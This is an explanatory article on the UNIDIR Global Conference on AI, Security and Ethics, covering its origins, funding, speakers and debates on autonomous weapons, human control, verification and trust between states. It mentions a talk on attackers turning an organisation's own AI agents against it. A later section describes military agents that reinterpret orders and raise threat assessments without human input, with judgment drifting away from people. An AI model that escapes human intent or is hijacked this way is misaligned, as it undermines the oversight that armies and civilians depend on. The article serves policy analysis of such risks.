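# The UNIDIR Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics

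## How the conference began and how it is run

The Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics is a two-day meeting in Geneva about how armed forces and security services use artificial intelligence. It takes place online and at the Palais des Nations, the main United Nations building in the city, and anyone can register. Diplomats, military officers, company staff, academics and people from civil society give talks and sit on panels. The conference is for discussion, and states don't sign agreements there. It has met twice, on 27–28 March 2025 and on 18–19 June 2026.

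The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous research institute within the UN, runs the conference through its Security and Technology Programme, under Giacomo Persi Paoli. UNIDIR marked its forty-fifth anniversary in 2025 and also works on nuclear weapons, small arms and space. It has to raise most of its own money. According to UNIDIR's *Funding and support*, 44 donors, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, contributed 12 million dollars in 2025. The UN's regular budget adds a modest sum.

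Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action. UN texts call them lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. Military AI is a broader term for all uses of AI by armed forces, including intelligence, logistics, planning and training as well as weapons. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. These discussions take place in a Group of Governmental Experts (the CCW expert group). The conference covers all of military AI and some civilian technology.

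Most military AI does not fire weapons, and UNIDIR describes autonomous weapons as a very specific subset of it. That description is slightly too simple, because a weapon can be highly autonomous without AI. *Benchmark I* (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026), UNIDIR's account of what speakers said about governance at the first conference, gives the example of Goalkeeper, a gun system that has protected Dutch warships from incoming missiles for decades. Goalkeeper works largely on its own, but it runs on an optimization algorithm that the Dutch defence ministry does not count as AI.

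### From Bellagio to Geneva

The conference grew out of a smaller series of expert meetings, the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE). UNIDIR launched RAISE with Microsoft in March 2024 at the Bellagio Center in Italy. According to UNIDIR, the participants came mainly from industry and the research community, with a few government representatives. They reviewed how armed forces and security services were using AI, and then chose the areas in which they thought guidance was most needed. They settled on six:

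- knowledge and capacity-building, which includes a shared vocabulary and a common list of risks;
- trust-building, between states but also in the technology and in the people who make and use it;
- the human element, an umbrella term for human control, judgment, oversight or intent in the use of an AI system;
- data practices, meaning how organisations collect, store and share the data that AI systems depend on;
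- life cycle management, from a system's design to its retirement;
- addressing destabilization, meaning the ways in which AI could cause or worsen insecurity.

Afina and Persi Paoli (2024), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, turned these into recommendations. They explain that RAISE began with the military domain because diplomatic work was already under way there, and that UNIDIR intended to extend it later to national, environmental and human security.

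A second roundtable followed in Seoul on 4–6 September 2024, a few days before a state-led summit on military AI in the same city. UNIDIR's *The Second Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE)* lists the roundtable's tasks as analysing current approaches to AI in defence, applying the six themes to real settings, and drawing up a work plan. In October, UNIDIR and Microsoft presented RAISE to diplomats at UN headquarters in New York, with speakers from Kenya's defence ministry and the Dutch mission. These meetings all preceded the first conference, which was held in March 2025.

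UNIDIR (2026) says it added a large open event to a small roundtable to bring together two separate conversations about military AI, one on international law and global norms and the other on technical design and corporate governance. It says it also wanted to hear from all five of the UN's regional groups. The timing also suited UNIDIR because states had only a few weeks left to send the Secretary-General their views on military AI.

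Many of the people on the conference programme still come from RAISE. UNIDIR's *RAISE* lists 26 members and notes that others prefer not to be listed. Of the 26, eleven had a part in the 2025 programme and nine in the 2026 programme, counting UNIDIR staff.

### How a programme comes together

Most of the programme comes from an open call for abstracts. UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* invited proposals under three headings: technology, governance and use-cases. Authors could offer a poster, a demonstration, a lightning talk or a deep dive. The call closed on 6 April, and UNIDIR promised to announce the accepted submissions by 17 April, two months before the event. UNIDIR would pay for the author of the best abstract under each heading to travel to Geneva. Everyone else apparently had to pay their own fare or represent an employer that would pay it, which matters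 because the conference wants to hear from people in poorer countries.

In 2025 a jury of five people from outside UNIDIR helped to review the abstracts. Afina and Mannsperger name the jurors, and RAISE's member list gives their positions: Alexi Drew, a policy adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC); Major Jamal Mohamed Hassan, an official of Kenya's defence ministry; Calum Inverarity, a researcher at the Open Data Institute; Michael Karimian, a director at Microsoft; and Magdalena Pacholska, a research fellow at the University of Haifa. Although the jury was independent of UNIDIR's staff, all five belong to RAISE, the group from which the conference came.

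The formats differ mainly in length. A lightning talk lasts five minutes, or ten at most. A deep dive gives one or two people about half an hour to present a subject in depth. Panels run for 45 to 90 minutes. "Fireside chats" are interviews with a single senior figure, such as Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, in 2026. Posters hang outside the conference room. The 2025 collection included work by Eduardo Migon of the Brazilian Army's Military Institute of Engineering, so the poster session is one way for people whose governments are not on the panels to take part. The second edition added a demonstration stand, where Jason Warner showed a database of military AI projects. It also added an exercise in which IBM Consulting collected participants' ideas over the two days and presented the result on the last afternoon.

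### Two different programmes

UNIDIR first advertised the 2025 conference as an academic day followed by a policy day. The agenda in UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2025* instead follows the six RAISE themes, three each day, but it keeps part of the original split. The first day covered destabilization, life cycle management and data practices, mostly through deep dives by specialists. The second covered the human element, capacity-building and trust-building, and ended with a ninety-minute panel of six ambassadors.

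UNIDIR dropped that scheme for 2026. Its *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* shows a technology day and a governance day, each divided into two clusters. The first day went from the basics ("Technology 101") to applications, and the second from the perspectives of different groups to reflections on what should come next. No session was named after any of the six themes, although their subjects appear throughout the agenda.

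The new topics give a fair idea of what had changed in fifteen months. Three lightning talks dealt with agentic AI, systems that carry out a chain of tasks with little supervision. One covered its use in cyber defence, another covered decision aids whose focus keeps changing, and the third covered attackers who turn an organisation's own agents against it. A panel discussed investors in military AI, a group absent from the 2025 agenda. Matthew Kennedy of the Oxford Internet Institute and Nathan Heath spoke about deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video) of prisoners of war and whether the laws of war can govern such deepfakes. Other sessions covered veterans' mental health, small island states, and the threat that quantum computers pose to the encryption on which AI systems rely.

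A count of the two agendas gives a rough picture of the change:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lightning talks | 6 | 16 |
| Deep dives | 12 | 13 |
| States with officials or officers speaking | 13 | 7 |
| Companies with a speaker | 6 | at least 10 |

The 2026 figure for states leaves out a British civil servant and a Pakistani official who spoke in a personal capacity. The figure for companies is a minimum, because it is hard to tell from their names whether some small organisations are businesses.

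More lightning talks let more newcomers speak, which is the purpose of an open call, but the topics get shallow treatment. Just before lunch on the first day in 2026, four speakers gave five-minute talks back to back, including the three talks on agentic AI. By late 2026 agents were already doing a large share of professional software work, and attackers were using them too, so fifteen minutes in two days seems too little.

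UNIDIR planned the conference as an annual event. The second edition came fifteen months after the first, in the same week as informal UN talks on military AI, when many of the diplomats involved were already in Geneva. UNIDIR had not announced a third edition by August 2026, although Afina and Mannsperger expect "subsequent editions".

### Who speaks and who does not

China, France and South Korea are the only states whose officials spoke at both editions. China sent its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, both times, and South Korea sent Song Si-jin both times. France sent a different ambassador each time. In 2025 the other officials and officers came from Denmark, Indonesia, Italy, the Netherlands, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines, Singapore, Trinidad and Tobago and the United Arab Emirates. In 2026 they came from Brazil, Egypt, Kenya and Russia. Russia was represented at a higher level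 than in 2025, when its only speaker was Vadim Kozyulin, a scholar at the country's diplomatic academy.

The number of governments fell by nearly half, but the change in the mix may matter more. The seven governments in 2026 included China, Russia, Brazil, Egypt and Kenya, and France was the only NATO member. In 2025 there were four NATO members, France, Denmark, Italy and the Netherlands.

No US government official appears on either agenda. This is the largest gap in the programme, since the United States has the biggest military budget in the world and most of the leading AI companies. Americans did attend from Google, Microsoft, Palantir, Berkeley and MIT. Jane Pinelis and Kerstin Vignard spoke both years for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its work for the Pentagon. Nate Allen, one of RAISE's public members, teaches at the Africa Center for Strategic Studies,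 which is part of the US Department of Defense. The US government also gave UNIDIR money in 2025. American officials may well have sat in the audience, but none explained or defended American policy from the platform, while Shen could do so for China twice.

Campaigns against autonomous weapons are also missing. Neither agenda lists Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a treaty on such weapons, or Human Rights Watch, one of its founders. The ICRC, which also wants new binding rules, appeared once in 2025, when Drew facilitated the session on life cycle management, and not at all in 2026. The civil society groups on the platform were mostly think tanks, foundations and professional bodies. Campaigners could still attend. Project Ploughshares' *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2025* announced that Branka Marijan, a senior researcher at the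 Canadian peace organisation, would be at the first edition. The agendas don't show whether groups like these submitted abstracts that the jury rejected, or never applied because they prefer to spend their time at the CCW expert group, where states might agree on rules.

Many UN bodies have taken part in the conference. The Office for Disarmament Affairs and the UN human rights office sent speakers to both editions. In 2025, the UN's telecommunications, development and food agencies and its peacekeeping department also took part.

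### Counting the audience

UNIDIR has published several figures for the size of the conference, and they do not measure the same thing. Three weeks before the first edition, UNIDIR (2025) announced that it would draw "nearly 500" people, in person and online. After the event, UNIDIR repeated this number as if it were a count. More than a year later, UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026) to the General Assembly gave a firmer figure of more than 500 participants in Geneva and another 6,000 online. That made the conference the best-attended event in UNIDIR's history, with roughly a third of the 20,000 or so people who took part in any UNIDIR event that year.

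UNIDIR gives a much bigger number when it appeals to donors. Its *Call for financial contributions* (2026) states that the first edition, in 2025, "reached over half a million people". UNIDIR puts the second edition's reach at more than 320,000, a fall of about a third if it measured both in the same way. Reach in this sense usually means everyone who may have seen a post or a clip, and UNIDIR does not explain how it calculated either total. Reach in 2025 was more than 75 times attendance, so the 2026 figure is a poor guide to how many people followed the second conference. An attendance count for 2026 should appear in the next director's report, in mid-2027.

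### Who pays, and the argument about companies

UNIDIR publicly asks for money for the conference. Before the first edition, UNIDIR's *Call for Sponsorships* (2025) invited states, foundations, companies and individuals to give any amount. The money would bring speakers to Geneva, particularly from the Global South, and pay for publicity and publications. In return, UNIDIR offered sponsors public acknowledgement, and for 2026 it offered to display donors' logos on the event's web page.

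France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, South Korea and Switzerland support the AI work of the programme that runs the conference, and Microsoft also supports the programme. The 2024 list of supporters included Czechia, Norway and the United Kingdom but not France. Microsoft co-sponsored both editions of the conference. Advai, a London company that tests AI systems for defence and other customers, also supported the first.

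Funders and speakers overlap a good deal. Four of the six ambassadors on the closing panel in 2025 represented governments that pay for the programme. Karimian, of Microsoft, spoke at both editions and served on the 2025 jury. Advai's chief executive, David Sully, and its head of defence, Ben Fawcett, both spoke in 2025, Fawcett on how technical validation can reduce the risks of AI in defence. Fawcett returned in 2026 with a half-hour session on the Advai Model Arena, the company's product for comparing AI systems before a defence ministry buys one. Advai sells tests, and the officials in the audience are possible customers, though Fawcett may be right that ministries should test more.

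By 2026 the companies on the programme were also more directly involved in warfare. In 2025, company speakers came from the two sponsors and from Google, Hitachi America, Volvo Cars and Comand AI, a French maker of military software. The 2026 agenda lists Palantir, whose software armed forces use for intelligence and targeting, and the arms makers Helsing, Kongsberg and Defence Industries Corporation of Nigeria.

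The worry is that companies will help to shape rules that ought to bind them. Speakers at the conference voiced some of this worry themselves. In UN News' *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'*, a report on the first edition, Arnaud Valli of Comand AI says bluntly that his firm is a private company that also seeks profit. The article adds that companies and officials largely agree on principles, but that these may conflict with the companies' profits. Afina and Mannsperger record the similar point that the values in an AI system depend partly on the commercial incentives behind it.

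UNIDIR involves companies because it believes nobody can write workable rules without the people who build the technology. Afina and Persi Paoli argue that much of the research and investment in military AI is private, and that rules must be technically feasible if anyone is to apply them. They also expect companies that take part to commit to responsible conduct, and buyers and governments to trust them more as a result. Gosia Loj, then co-deputy head of the programme, told the 2025 conference that it was "absolutely indispensable to have this community engaged from the outset".

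This is a good argument for inviting companies, but a much weaker one for taking their money, and weaker still for giving a sponsor's employee a say over abstracts, since UNIDIR could have put Karimian on a panel without doing either. Afina and Mannsperger note that the jurors acted independently of their employers, but they mention no rule for abstracts from a sponsor. However, UNIDIR says it needs 16.9 million dollars, well above what donors gave in 2025, and without sponsors it could probably bring fewer speakers from poor countries.

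Nothing in the agendas suggests that sponsors dictated what anyone said. Seven of the 51 speakers in 2025 were company staff. In 2026 Karimian and Wafa Ben Hassine of the UN human rights office were on a panel about whether international norms influence industry practice, a difficult subject for a sponsor.

If the companies influence the conference, they more likely do so by shaping where the discussion starts. A meeting mainly of industry representatives and researchers chose the six themes, most of which concern how to build and use military AI well. The meeting's recommendations include setting "red lines", with the warning that these must be based on evidence and not on exaggerated fears. Afina and Mannsperger write that speakers at the conference treated governance as a foundation for security "rather than as a brake on capability". Companies can accept that starting point more easily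 than campaigners can. In 2025, Peggy Hicks of the UN human rights office did present the case for a ban, citing the Secretary-General's call for a treaty against weapons that operate without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war.

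## Autonomous weapons and the human element

The speakers who discussed autonomous weapons in 2025 largely agreed that people should stay in charge of lethal force. They disagreed about what a person has to do to be in charge, and about whether the law already requires it.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres took the broadest position. He wrote in the *Secretary-General's message to the Inaugural Global Conference on "AI, Security and Ethics"* (2025) that humans "must always retain control over decision-making functions" and that nobody should leave life-and-death situations to "chance, code, or corporate interest". The message does not mention a ban. The binding treaty that Guterres has called for elsewhere, and that Peggy Hicks cited at the conference, is much narrower because it would prohibit only some autonomous weapons. A government could welcome the message and oppose the treaty,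 because the message does not specify which decisions it covers or what control over them involves.

According to UN News, Hicks gave a practical reason for leaving such decisions to people, arguing that legal judgments that depend on context are as hard to turn into software now as they were in 2013. That year, Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, wrote the report that started the UN debate on autonomous weapons.

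Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR told the panel on the human element that current humanitarian law (the laws of war) contains "no specific and precise obligation" to include a human element, which complicates the case made in the message and by the campaigners. Many states think that only people can meet the law's requirements to tell fighters from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. Afina and Mannsperger also record the argument that a person may be a liability, since people commit many of the violations. States and individuals remain responsible for buying and using the machine, whatever it does. Afina therefore thinks the useful question is how human involvement helps an army obey the law.

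Guterres wants a new rule, so this does not refute him, but it means that supporters of a ban have to argue for changing the law, or at least clarifying it. In UNIDIR's regional consultations, states were divided on whether that is necessary. Pak Shun Ng of Singapore's defence ministry was wary of training for officials that focuses only on risks and drifts towards calls for bans. Ng thought it left states badly placed to make their own decisions.

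Jovana Davidovic, a senior researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), defended a position that allows for more autonomy. According to Afina and Mannsperger's *Benchmark III*, Davidovic held that the important thing is to preserve "appropriate human intention", which need not mean "having a human as the final presser of the button". An officer who sets the type of target, the area and the time before launch may decide more than an operator who has ten seconds to click "approve".

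Paolo Benanti of the Pontifical Gregorian University argued that governments should decide what lethal autonomy they will permit before they field the weapons. Drawing on the political scientist Langdon Winner, he said that deploying a technology redistributes power and risk and narrows the choices people have afterwards. He added that a system is much harder to change once it is part of military doctrine and purchasing contracts.

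### Three questions about a targeting tool

Phrases such as "meaningful human control" give army lawyers and procurement officers little guidance. Davidovic argued that anyone writing a rule on human involvement should decide why a person should be involved, in what way, and at which stage of targeting.

Imagine a program that goes through drone video and intercepted calls and gives a commander a daily list of buildings that may be ammunition stores. (This is an illustration, not a case from the conference.)

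Davidovic named four purposes for involving a person: safety, responsibility, human dignity and the stability of institutions. If the purpose is safety, the army should put people wherever they catch the most errors, which trials can show. An analyst with the original video may do better than the commander. If a second sensor did better than either, safety alone would give no reason to keep a person. Responsibility would require a named officer to approve each building and know enough to deserve the blame for a mistake, even if the officer's check never improved the list. Dignity would require somebody to weigh each decision to kill, however accurate the program was. Stability, the vaguest of the four, could suffer if the public lost trust in an army that seemed to let software run its wars.

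The kinds of involvement also differ more than the usual phrases suggest:

| Type | What it would mean for the list of buildings |
|---|---|
| Control | The commander can halt a strike that is under way |
| Judgment | The commander weighs each building's military value against the likely harm to people nearby |
| Deliberation | The commander reasons the case through, perhaps with a legal adviser, before deciding |
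| Intent | The program lists only the sort of building that the commander meant |

Davidovic does not insist that a person approve each strike, because a commander can try to secure intent before the operation starts.

Targeting starts with the commander's aims, followed by finding targets, validating them, choosing weapons, carrying out the attack and assessing the damage. The imagined program is used mostly to find targets. A commander who approves the finished list never sees the footage that the program misread, so this approval comes too late to catch many of the mistakes.

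With all three points settled, "a human must exercise judgment" might, for example, require a trained analyst who has seen the original video to confirm each building's military use before it goes on the list, and a named officer to weigh the expected civilian harm before each strike. An inspector could check an army's records against those requirements. States would still have to argue about which purpose matters most, because answering the three questions does not settle that.

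Davidovic published a short version of the framework seven months after the conference. *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (Davidovic, 2025) calls for a careful taxonomy of the ways people can exert control. According to PRIO (2025), the article builds directly on conversations in Geneva.

During the talk, Davidovic also polled the audience on a scenario in which AI-enabled targeting had harmed civilians. Participants thought responsibility would most likely rest with more than one actor. Afina and Mannsperger don't report the question's wording or the number of votes, but the poll would show little even if they did, because the voters had chosen to attend a conference on AI and ethics and were in the middle of a talk on how complicated human involvement is. "More than one" is also an easy answer, since voters could choose it without saying whether the developer, the buyer or the commander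 should face a court.

### Precise rules or an agreed term

Afina and Mannsperger conclude that governments should prioritize precise requirements over an agreed term for the human element. They present this as the direction of the conference's discussions, but it is closer to the thesis of one speaker, Davidovic, whom most of the supporting footnotes cite. PRIO drew a similar lesson, that experts wanted concrete policy recommendations instead of broad discussion, but it employs Davidovic.

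The thesis is partly right. Allies can work together without a common term. According to The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, Australia's coalition partners share the same legal basis but use three different policy phrases for AI in targeting. The American phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Two states can also agree to the same phrase and mean different things by it.

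But Davidovic's own account shows that the choice of term has consequences. Diplomats have moved from "meaningful human control" towards "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which the CCW expert group's December 2025 draft uses. Davidovic thinks that "judgment" describes some operations better and that states that dislike limits on their forces find it easier to accept. Unlike a promise of control, a promise of judgment alone does not commit a state to ensuring that somebody can intervene. The state may make its judgment before launch and have no way to call the weapon back.

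Vague rules can also work. The laws of war forbid attacks that would cause "excessive" civilian harm without giving a number, and armies use manuals, training and legal advice to turn that word into procedures. A rule that binds everyone may protect more people than one states can ignore, even if it is less precise.

Those who want a treaty would add that delay does harm. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) deals with decision support, but it helps explain why campaigners are reluctant to wait. It warns that the standard of civilian protection "drifts downward" as states accept less human judgment and treat a program's probabilities as legal assessments. If so, states could spend years refining requirements and end up with ones modelled on whatever armies had got used to by then. Benanti's point about the cost of late changes also supports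 the campaigners. It seems better to set a binding minimum now and add the detail later, although the states that dislike limits would have to agree to it.

### Why jamming rewards autonomy

Armed forces also have a practical reason to take people out of the loop. Troels Boe, an adviser to Denmark's technology ambassador in Silicon Valley, explained it in a talk on drones in cities, which Afina and Mannsperger summarise in *Benchmark II*.

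The main defence against a small drone is a jammer, which disrupts the radio link between the drone and its operator. A drone that depends on its operator's instructions then loses its way, but one that navigates with a stored map of the terrain keeps flying. Jamming therefore favours autonomy over remote control, and it becomes less effective as drones become more autonomous.

Boe was describing navigation, and a drone that flies to a programmed destination does not choose its own target. But it is a short step from there to letting the drone recognise and follow a target itself, because an attacker who has lost the link to the drone would otherwise have to accept missing a target that moves.

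In Davidovic's terms, jamming removes control but leaves intact any judgment someone exercised before launch. A rule requiring a live link to an operator would therefore handicap an army most where the enemy jams most. This makes it hard to persuade states at war to accept such a rule, and it helps explain the appeal of "judgment". It also strengthens the case for deciding early, since the incentive to operate without a link will persist during negotiations.

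### The uses that get less attention

Alexi Drew of the ICRC complained that debate about weapons draws attention away from other military uses of AI, such as intelligence analysis and command and control, which are already more mature and widespread. Afina and Mannsperger attribute this partly to the long CCW discussions, which they say shaped how diplomats think about military AI as a whole. The danger is that officials come to believe no rules apply to military AI other than lethal weapons. A wrong assessment from an intelligence program can contribute to a decision that harms thousands of people.

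Other talks in 2025 support Drew's point. Jeroen van der Vlugt of the Dutch defence ministry described how tens of thousands of military personnel had started using public chatbots not designed for sensitive government information. The ministry responded by building a version cut off from the internet. Naveen Kumar Samuel Kori, of the Centre for Public Policy and Good Governance, spoke about surveillance on the border between India and China, where software that mistakes a harmless crossing for an incursion could start a crisis without controlling any weapon. Kori proposed that the two countries create a joint mechanism for AI incidents on the border.

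Avishan Bodjnoud of the UN's peacekeeping department presented a more cautious approach, a language model that helps soldiers search the records of 71 missions. Its designers require a human decision-maker, and they rule out live operational advice because the model has no information about events after its training. AI agents can now read live data, which weakens that reason, so the limit would last only as long as the UN chose to keep it.

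### Agents that reorder their own tasks

The 2026 programme linked weapons and decision support more closely. It included a five-minute talk by Ulysse Richard of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, "Who's in the loop when the loop keeps moving?", on what happens when fixed rules are applied to decision aids that retain information and reprioritize. Davidovic (2026) had examined the same problem at length two months earlier, outside the conference, in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*

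Davidovic examines agents built on language models that merge battlefield data and help manage operations. Such an agent can decide when it has enough evidence and when to ask a person. It interprets orders in ordinary language, splits them into smaller goals and reorders those goals as events change. It also retains earlier information. For example, if somebody rated an area low-threat six hours ago and new radar data resemble a pattern that came before an earlier ambush, the agent may raise the threat level by itself. An officer who sees the change cannot easily tell whether the agent had more information or made a mistake.

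All this is useful in a war, but it undermines the alternative to final human approval that Davidovic offered in 2025. Human intention can replace that approval only if the system preserves the intention, and an agent that keeps reinterpreting its orders may not.

Davidovic proposes, as a modest minimum, that human judgment must be part of the explanation of why a strike happened. A final human decision does not guarantee this. In Davidovic's analogy, a police officer gives a prosecutor the evidence against a suspect but leaves out a solid alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but the officer's selection of evidence explains it. Davidovic also doubts that testing before deployment is enough, because an AI agent adapts afterwards, and doubts that people can monitor the agent in real time without relying on another AI system.

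The analogy proves less than it seems to, because human staff have always filtered what commanders see. Having no person make the selection would be new, so it matters a great deal whether analysts can still inspect it. If they could check the discarded data in a sample of cases, people would still exercise some judgment, though perhaps too late to stop a particular strike.

Davidovic concludes that armies cannot justifiably use such agents for these lethal tasks now or in the foreseeable future, but rejects a ban as unrealistic because the agents are already arriving. The US defence department's strategy of January 2026 does call for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Davidovic recommends better testing, safeguards that a language model cannot reinterpret, and limits on how far removed human judgment may be from the outcome. Campaigners are unlikely to accept the agents'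 arrival as a reason to reject a ban. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* criticises the outlook in which human involvement becomes marginal as "techno-determinist". Governments may well be unlikely to adopt a ban, but Davidovic's own argument that these uses are unjustified gives them a reason to want one.

Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian Diplomatic Academy asked in another five-minute slot in 2026 whether machine analysis can reduce civilian harm. It might, if software noticed a school or a water main that tired staff had missed. ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) notes that armed forces increasingly use such tools to plan attacks and anticipate harm in cities, where civilian infrastructure is tightly connected. Human Rights Watch stresses the opposite risk, that people trust the machine too readily and that its errors and discriminatory patterns are hard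 to detect. Both effects could occur in the same headquarters. To find out which is larger, researchers would have to compare the number of civilians hurt in similar strikes planned with and without the software, but armed forces seldom publish the necessary records.

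## Trust between states, testing and verification

The 2025 conference closed with a panel on trust, where six ambassadors had to name one action that would build trust between countries. According to UN News, Shen Jian of China said that states need to "define a line of national security" in their export controls on high technology.

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Afina and Mannsperger report Shen's view that Beijing sees export controls as an attempt to contain China's development, and that reported pressure on other countries to restrict their own sales confirms this for Beijing. Governments often defend the controls by arguing that any transfer of technology could strengthen the buyer's armed forces, which sets no obvious limit on what they can restrict. Shen expected this to produce separate AI industries with separate rules.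 Talks such as those in the CCW expert group would then lose the shared technical basis they depend on.

This account leaves out that distrust also leads to export controls. Washington restricts the chips partly because it does not trust what China would do with them. China uses export controls too. A week after the panel, Beijing began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths, metals used in magnets, missiles and many other products, citing national security.

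Shen (2025) again urged states to lift excessive export controls in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian*, delivered at the General Assembly that October. Shen also said that rules on military AI would increase trust between states, whereas in Geneva Shen had treated trust as something states need before they can govern AI together.

Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands made the most practical proposal, which was for states to tell each other how they assess the risks of a military AI system and how they test it, including in realistic conditions that bring out failures before deployment. A government could do this without revealing its code. The exchange might ease fears that a rival's system will attack by accident, but it would do little about fears that the rival intends to attack. An army that describes its tests in detail also reveals to enemies what it has not tested for.

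Song Si-jin of South Korea said that experience from arms control can help, but warned against using familiar analogies to cover up real differences. Bilal Ahmad of Pakistan thought that rules would be legitimate only if every region, countries at different levels of development, and the strongest military and technological powers had a say. Neither UN News nor Afina and Mannsperger record an answer from Camille Petit of France.

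Leonardo Bencini of Italy wanted to rebuild trust through multilateral institutions. In *Statement by Ambassador Leonardo Bencini*, Bencini (2025) complained that discussion of military AI is too fragmented and argued that one coherent framework would make it more predictable and open. Bencini welcomed Pakistan's attempt to bring AI into the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member negotiating body in Geneva, but admitted that its members had not agreed to this. The Conference has not produced a treaty since 1996, and it decides by consensus, so a single distrustful member could keep AI off its agenda. Bencini also suggested a more realistic option, a new process open to all states under a UN resolution.

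### Why AI is harder to inspect than a bomb

David Sully of Advai used to work for the organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests. He told the 2025 conference that the difficulty of policing AI weapons across borders is the part of regulation that "nobody wants to address".

AI leaves no physical trace comparable to those that help states monitor nuclear weapons. A nuclear test shakes the ground and can release radioactive gases, and sensors in other countries can detect both. A bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and count. With AI, inspectors cannot tell from a drone's clever behaviour whether it is following simple fixed rules, or from a hall full of chips what the owner runs on them. To check a limit on a particular system, they would need its source code, training data and operating logs. Afina and Mannsperger note that this would be far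 more intrusive than existing arms control. The owner could also change the software as soon as the inspectors left.

Most of this comparison comes from a five-minute talk by Joon Baek of Columbia University. Baek argued that chips are the easiest part of AI to track, since they have serial numbers, come from a few manufacturers and already fall under export controls. Baek also argued that verification cannot come before trust, so states should start with confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps such as hotlines and information exchange that reduce mistrust and the risk of accidental escalation. In a 2023 article for the think tank Chatham House, Afina and Patricia Lewis had argued that the nuclear model would not work for AI. This may explain why such a short talk has so much weight in UNIDIR's reports.

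Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, not the widely available hardware that Afina and Mannsperger say developers use, so counting chips could help to check a limit on training. It would not help to check a limit on what a drone may do, because a small finished model may run on one chip. If states track chips through export controls, they also rely on the policy that Shen blames for the mistrust.

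### Does trust have to come first?

The Cold War supports only part of Baek's order. The United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other very little in 1972, when they signed their first agreements limiting long-range nuclear missiles. Moscow would not admit inspectors, so each side counted the other's launchers from satellites, and both promised not to interfere. Verification came before trust and probably helped to create some. Regular inspections of missile sites began only with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy, which is closer to what Baek would predict.

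Satellites can also help monitor AI. The largest data centres are visible from orbit and use as much electricity as a city, so a government can roughly estimate a rival's computing power without asking permission, although it cannot see what the computers are doing.

Rafael Grossi, whose agency inspects nuclear sites, tends to describe inspection as a source of trust. Four days before the second conference, The Korea Times (2026) quoted him as saying that a nuclear power plant without the agency's reviews and safety checks inspires "no confidence". In April, Euronews (2026) reported his warning that a nuclear deal with Iran would be "an illusion of an agreement" without inspectors. Parties that distrust each other need inspection most, but it still requires the consent of the state concerned, and Iran had not let inspectors into the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025.

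Grossi was speaking about nuclear energy in both cases. UNIDIR interviewed him for forty minutes at the 2026 conference. People who want international rules for AI often name the IAEA as a model, but RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026) reports that Grossi opposes global control of AI. The Russian state news agency interviewed him less than three weeks after the conference.

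Others have tried to design checks that need less trust. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check projects that use thousands of high-end chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The checks are meant to show that a state is keeping to a rule without revealing its secrets. If one side tampers with one check, another may still expose the violation.

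States would have to agree to install this equipment, much of which engineers have yet to build or stress-test. Still, the proposal suggests that Baek's order is too strict for limits on large-scale training. That order looks about right for limits on the software in a weapon, because nobody has found a way to check that software without seeing it.

### Glossaries, borders and hotlines

The simplest confidence-building measure raised in 2025 was a shared glossary. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing said that vocabulary had caused trouble in unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese. One Chinese term covers both "AI safety" and "AI security", and the delegations understood "automatic" and "autonomous" differently. An American who proposes joint work on safety may mean preventing accidents, while a Chinese listener may hear an offer to work together on protecting systems from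 attack, which neither army would want. A glossary can clear up such confusion, but it cannot resolve disagreements that aren't about wording.

Bencini described a civilian scheme that might also serve as a model. The G7 countries have a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, and under Italy's presidency in 2024 they added a framework for tracking how companies apply it. A military version could ask defence ministries to publish how they apply their own principles, and would at least show which ministries refused.

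Naveen Kumar Samuel Kori proposed a joint mechanism for the border between China and India, so that the two governments could sort out an AI error before it led to fighting. The mechanism would cover technical and legal questions. Kori discussed three kinds of AI: drones that watch remote terrain, facial recognition, and software that predicts incidents from past data and sensor readings. These systems could misread harmless crossings or mistake an army's own equipment for an intruder's, and hackers could exploit their network connections.

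A 1996 agreement of this kind forbids both armies on the same border to open fire within two kilometres of the line between them. In June 2020 their soldiers fought in the Galwan valley with clubs and stones, and at least 24 died. The agreement did not prevent the clash, but it probably helped to stop the soldiers from using guns.

Hotlines have a similar record. Washington and Moscow set theirs up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. But a hotline only helps if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after American forces had shot down a Chinese balloon.

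AI may also leave states too little time to use a hotline. In written views sent to the UN, Pakistan warned that warfare at "machine speed" leaves people less time to decide and less room for diplomacy. It also feared that AI analysis of intelligence could give a state false confidence that a first strike on an enemy's nuclear forces would succeed. A hotline for AI incidents would therefore work better alongside a rule that automated systems must not retaliate before someone has had time to call.

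### The scholars and the Biden–Xi statement

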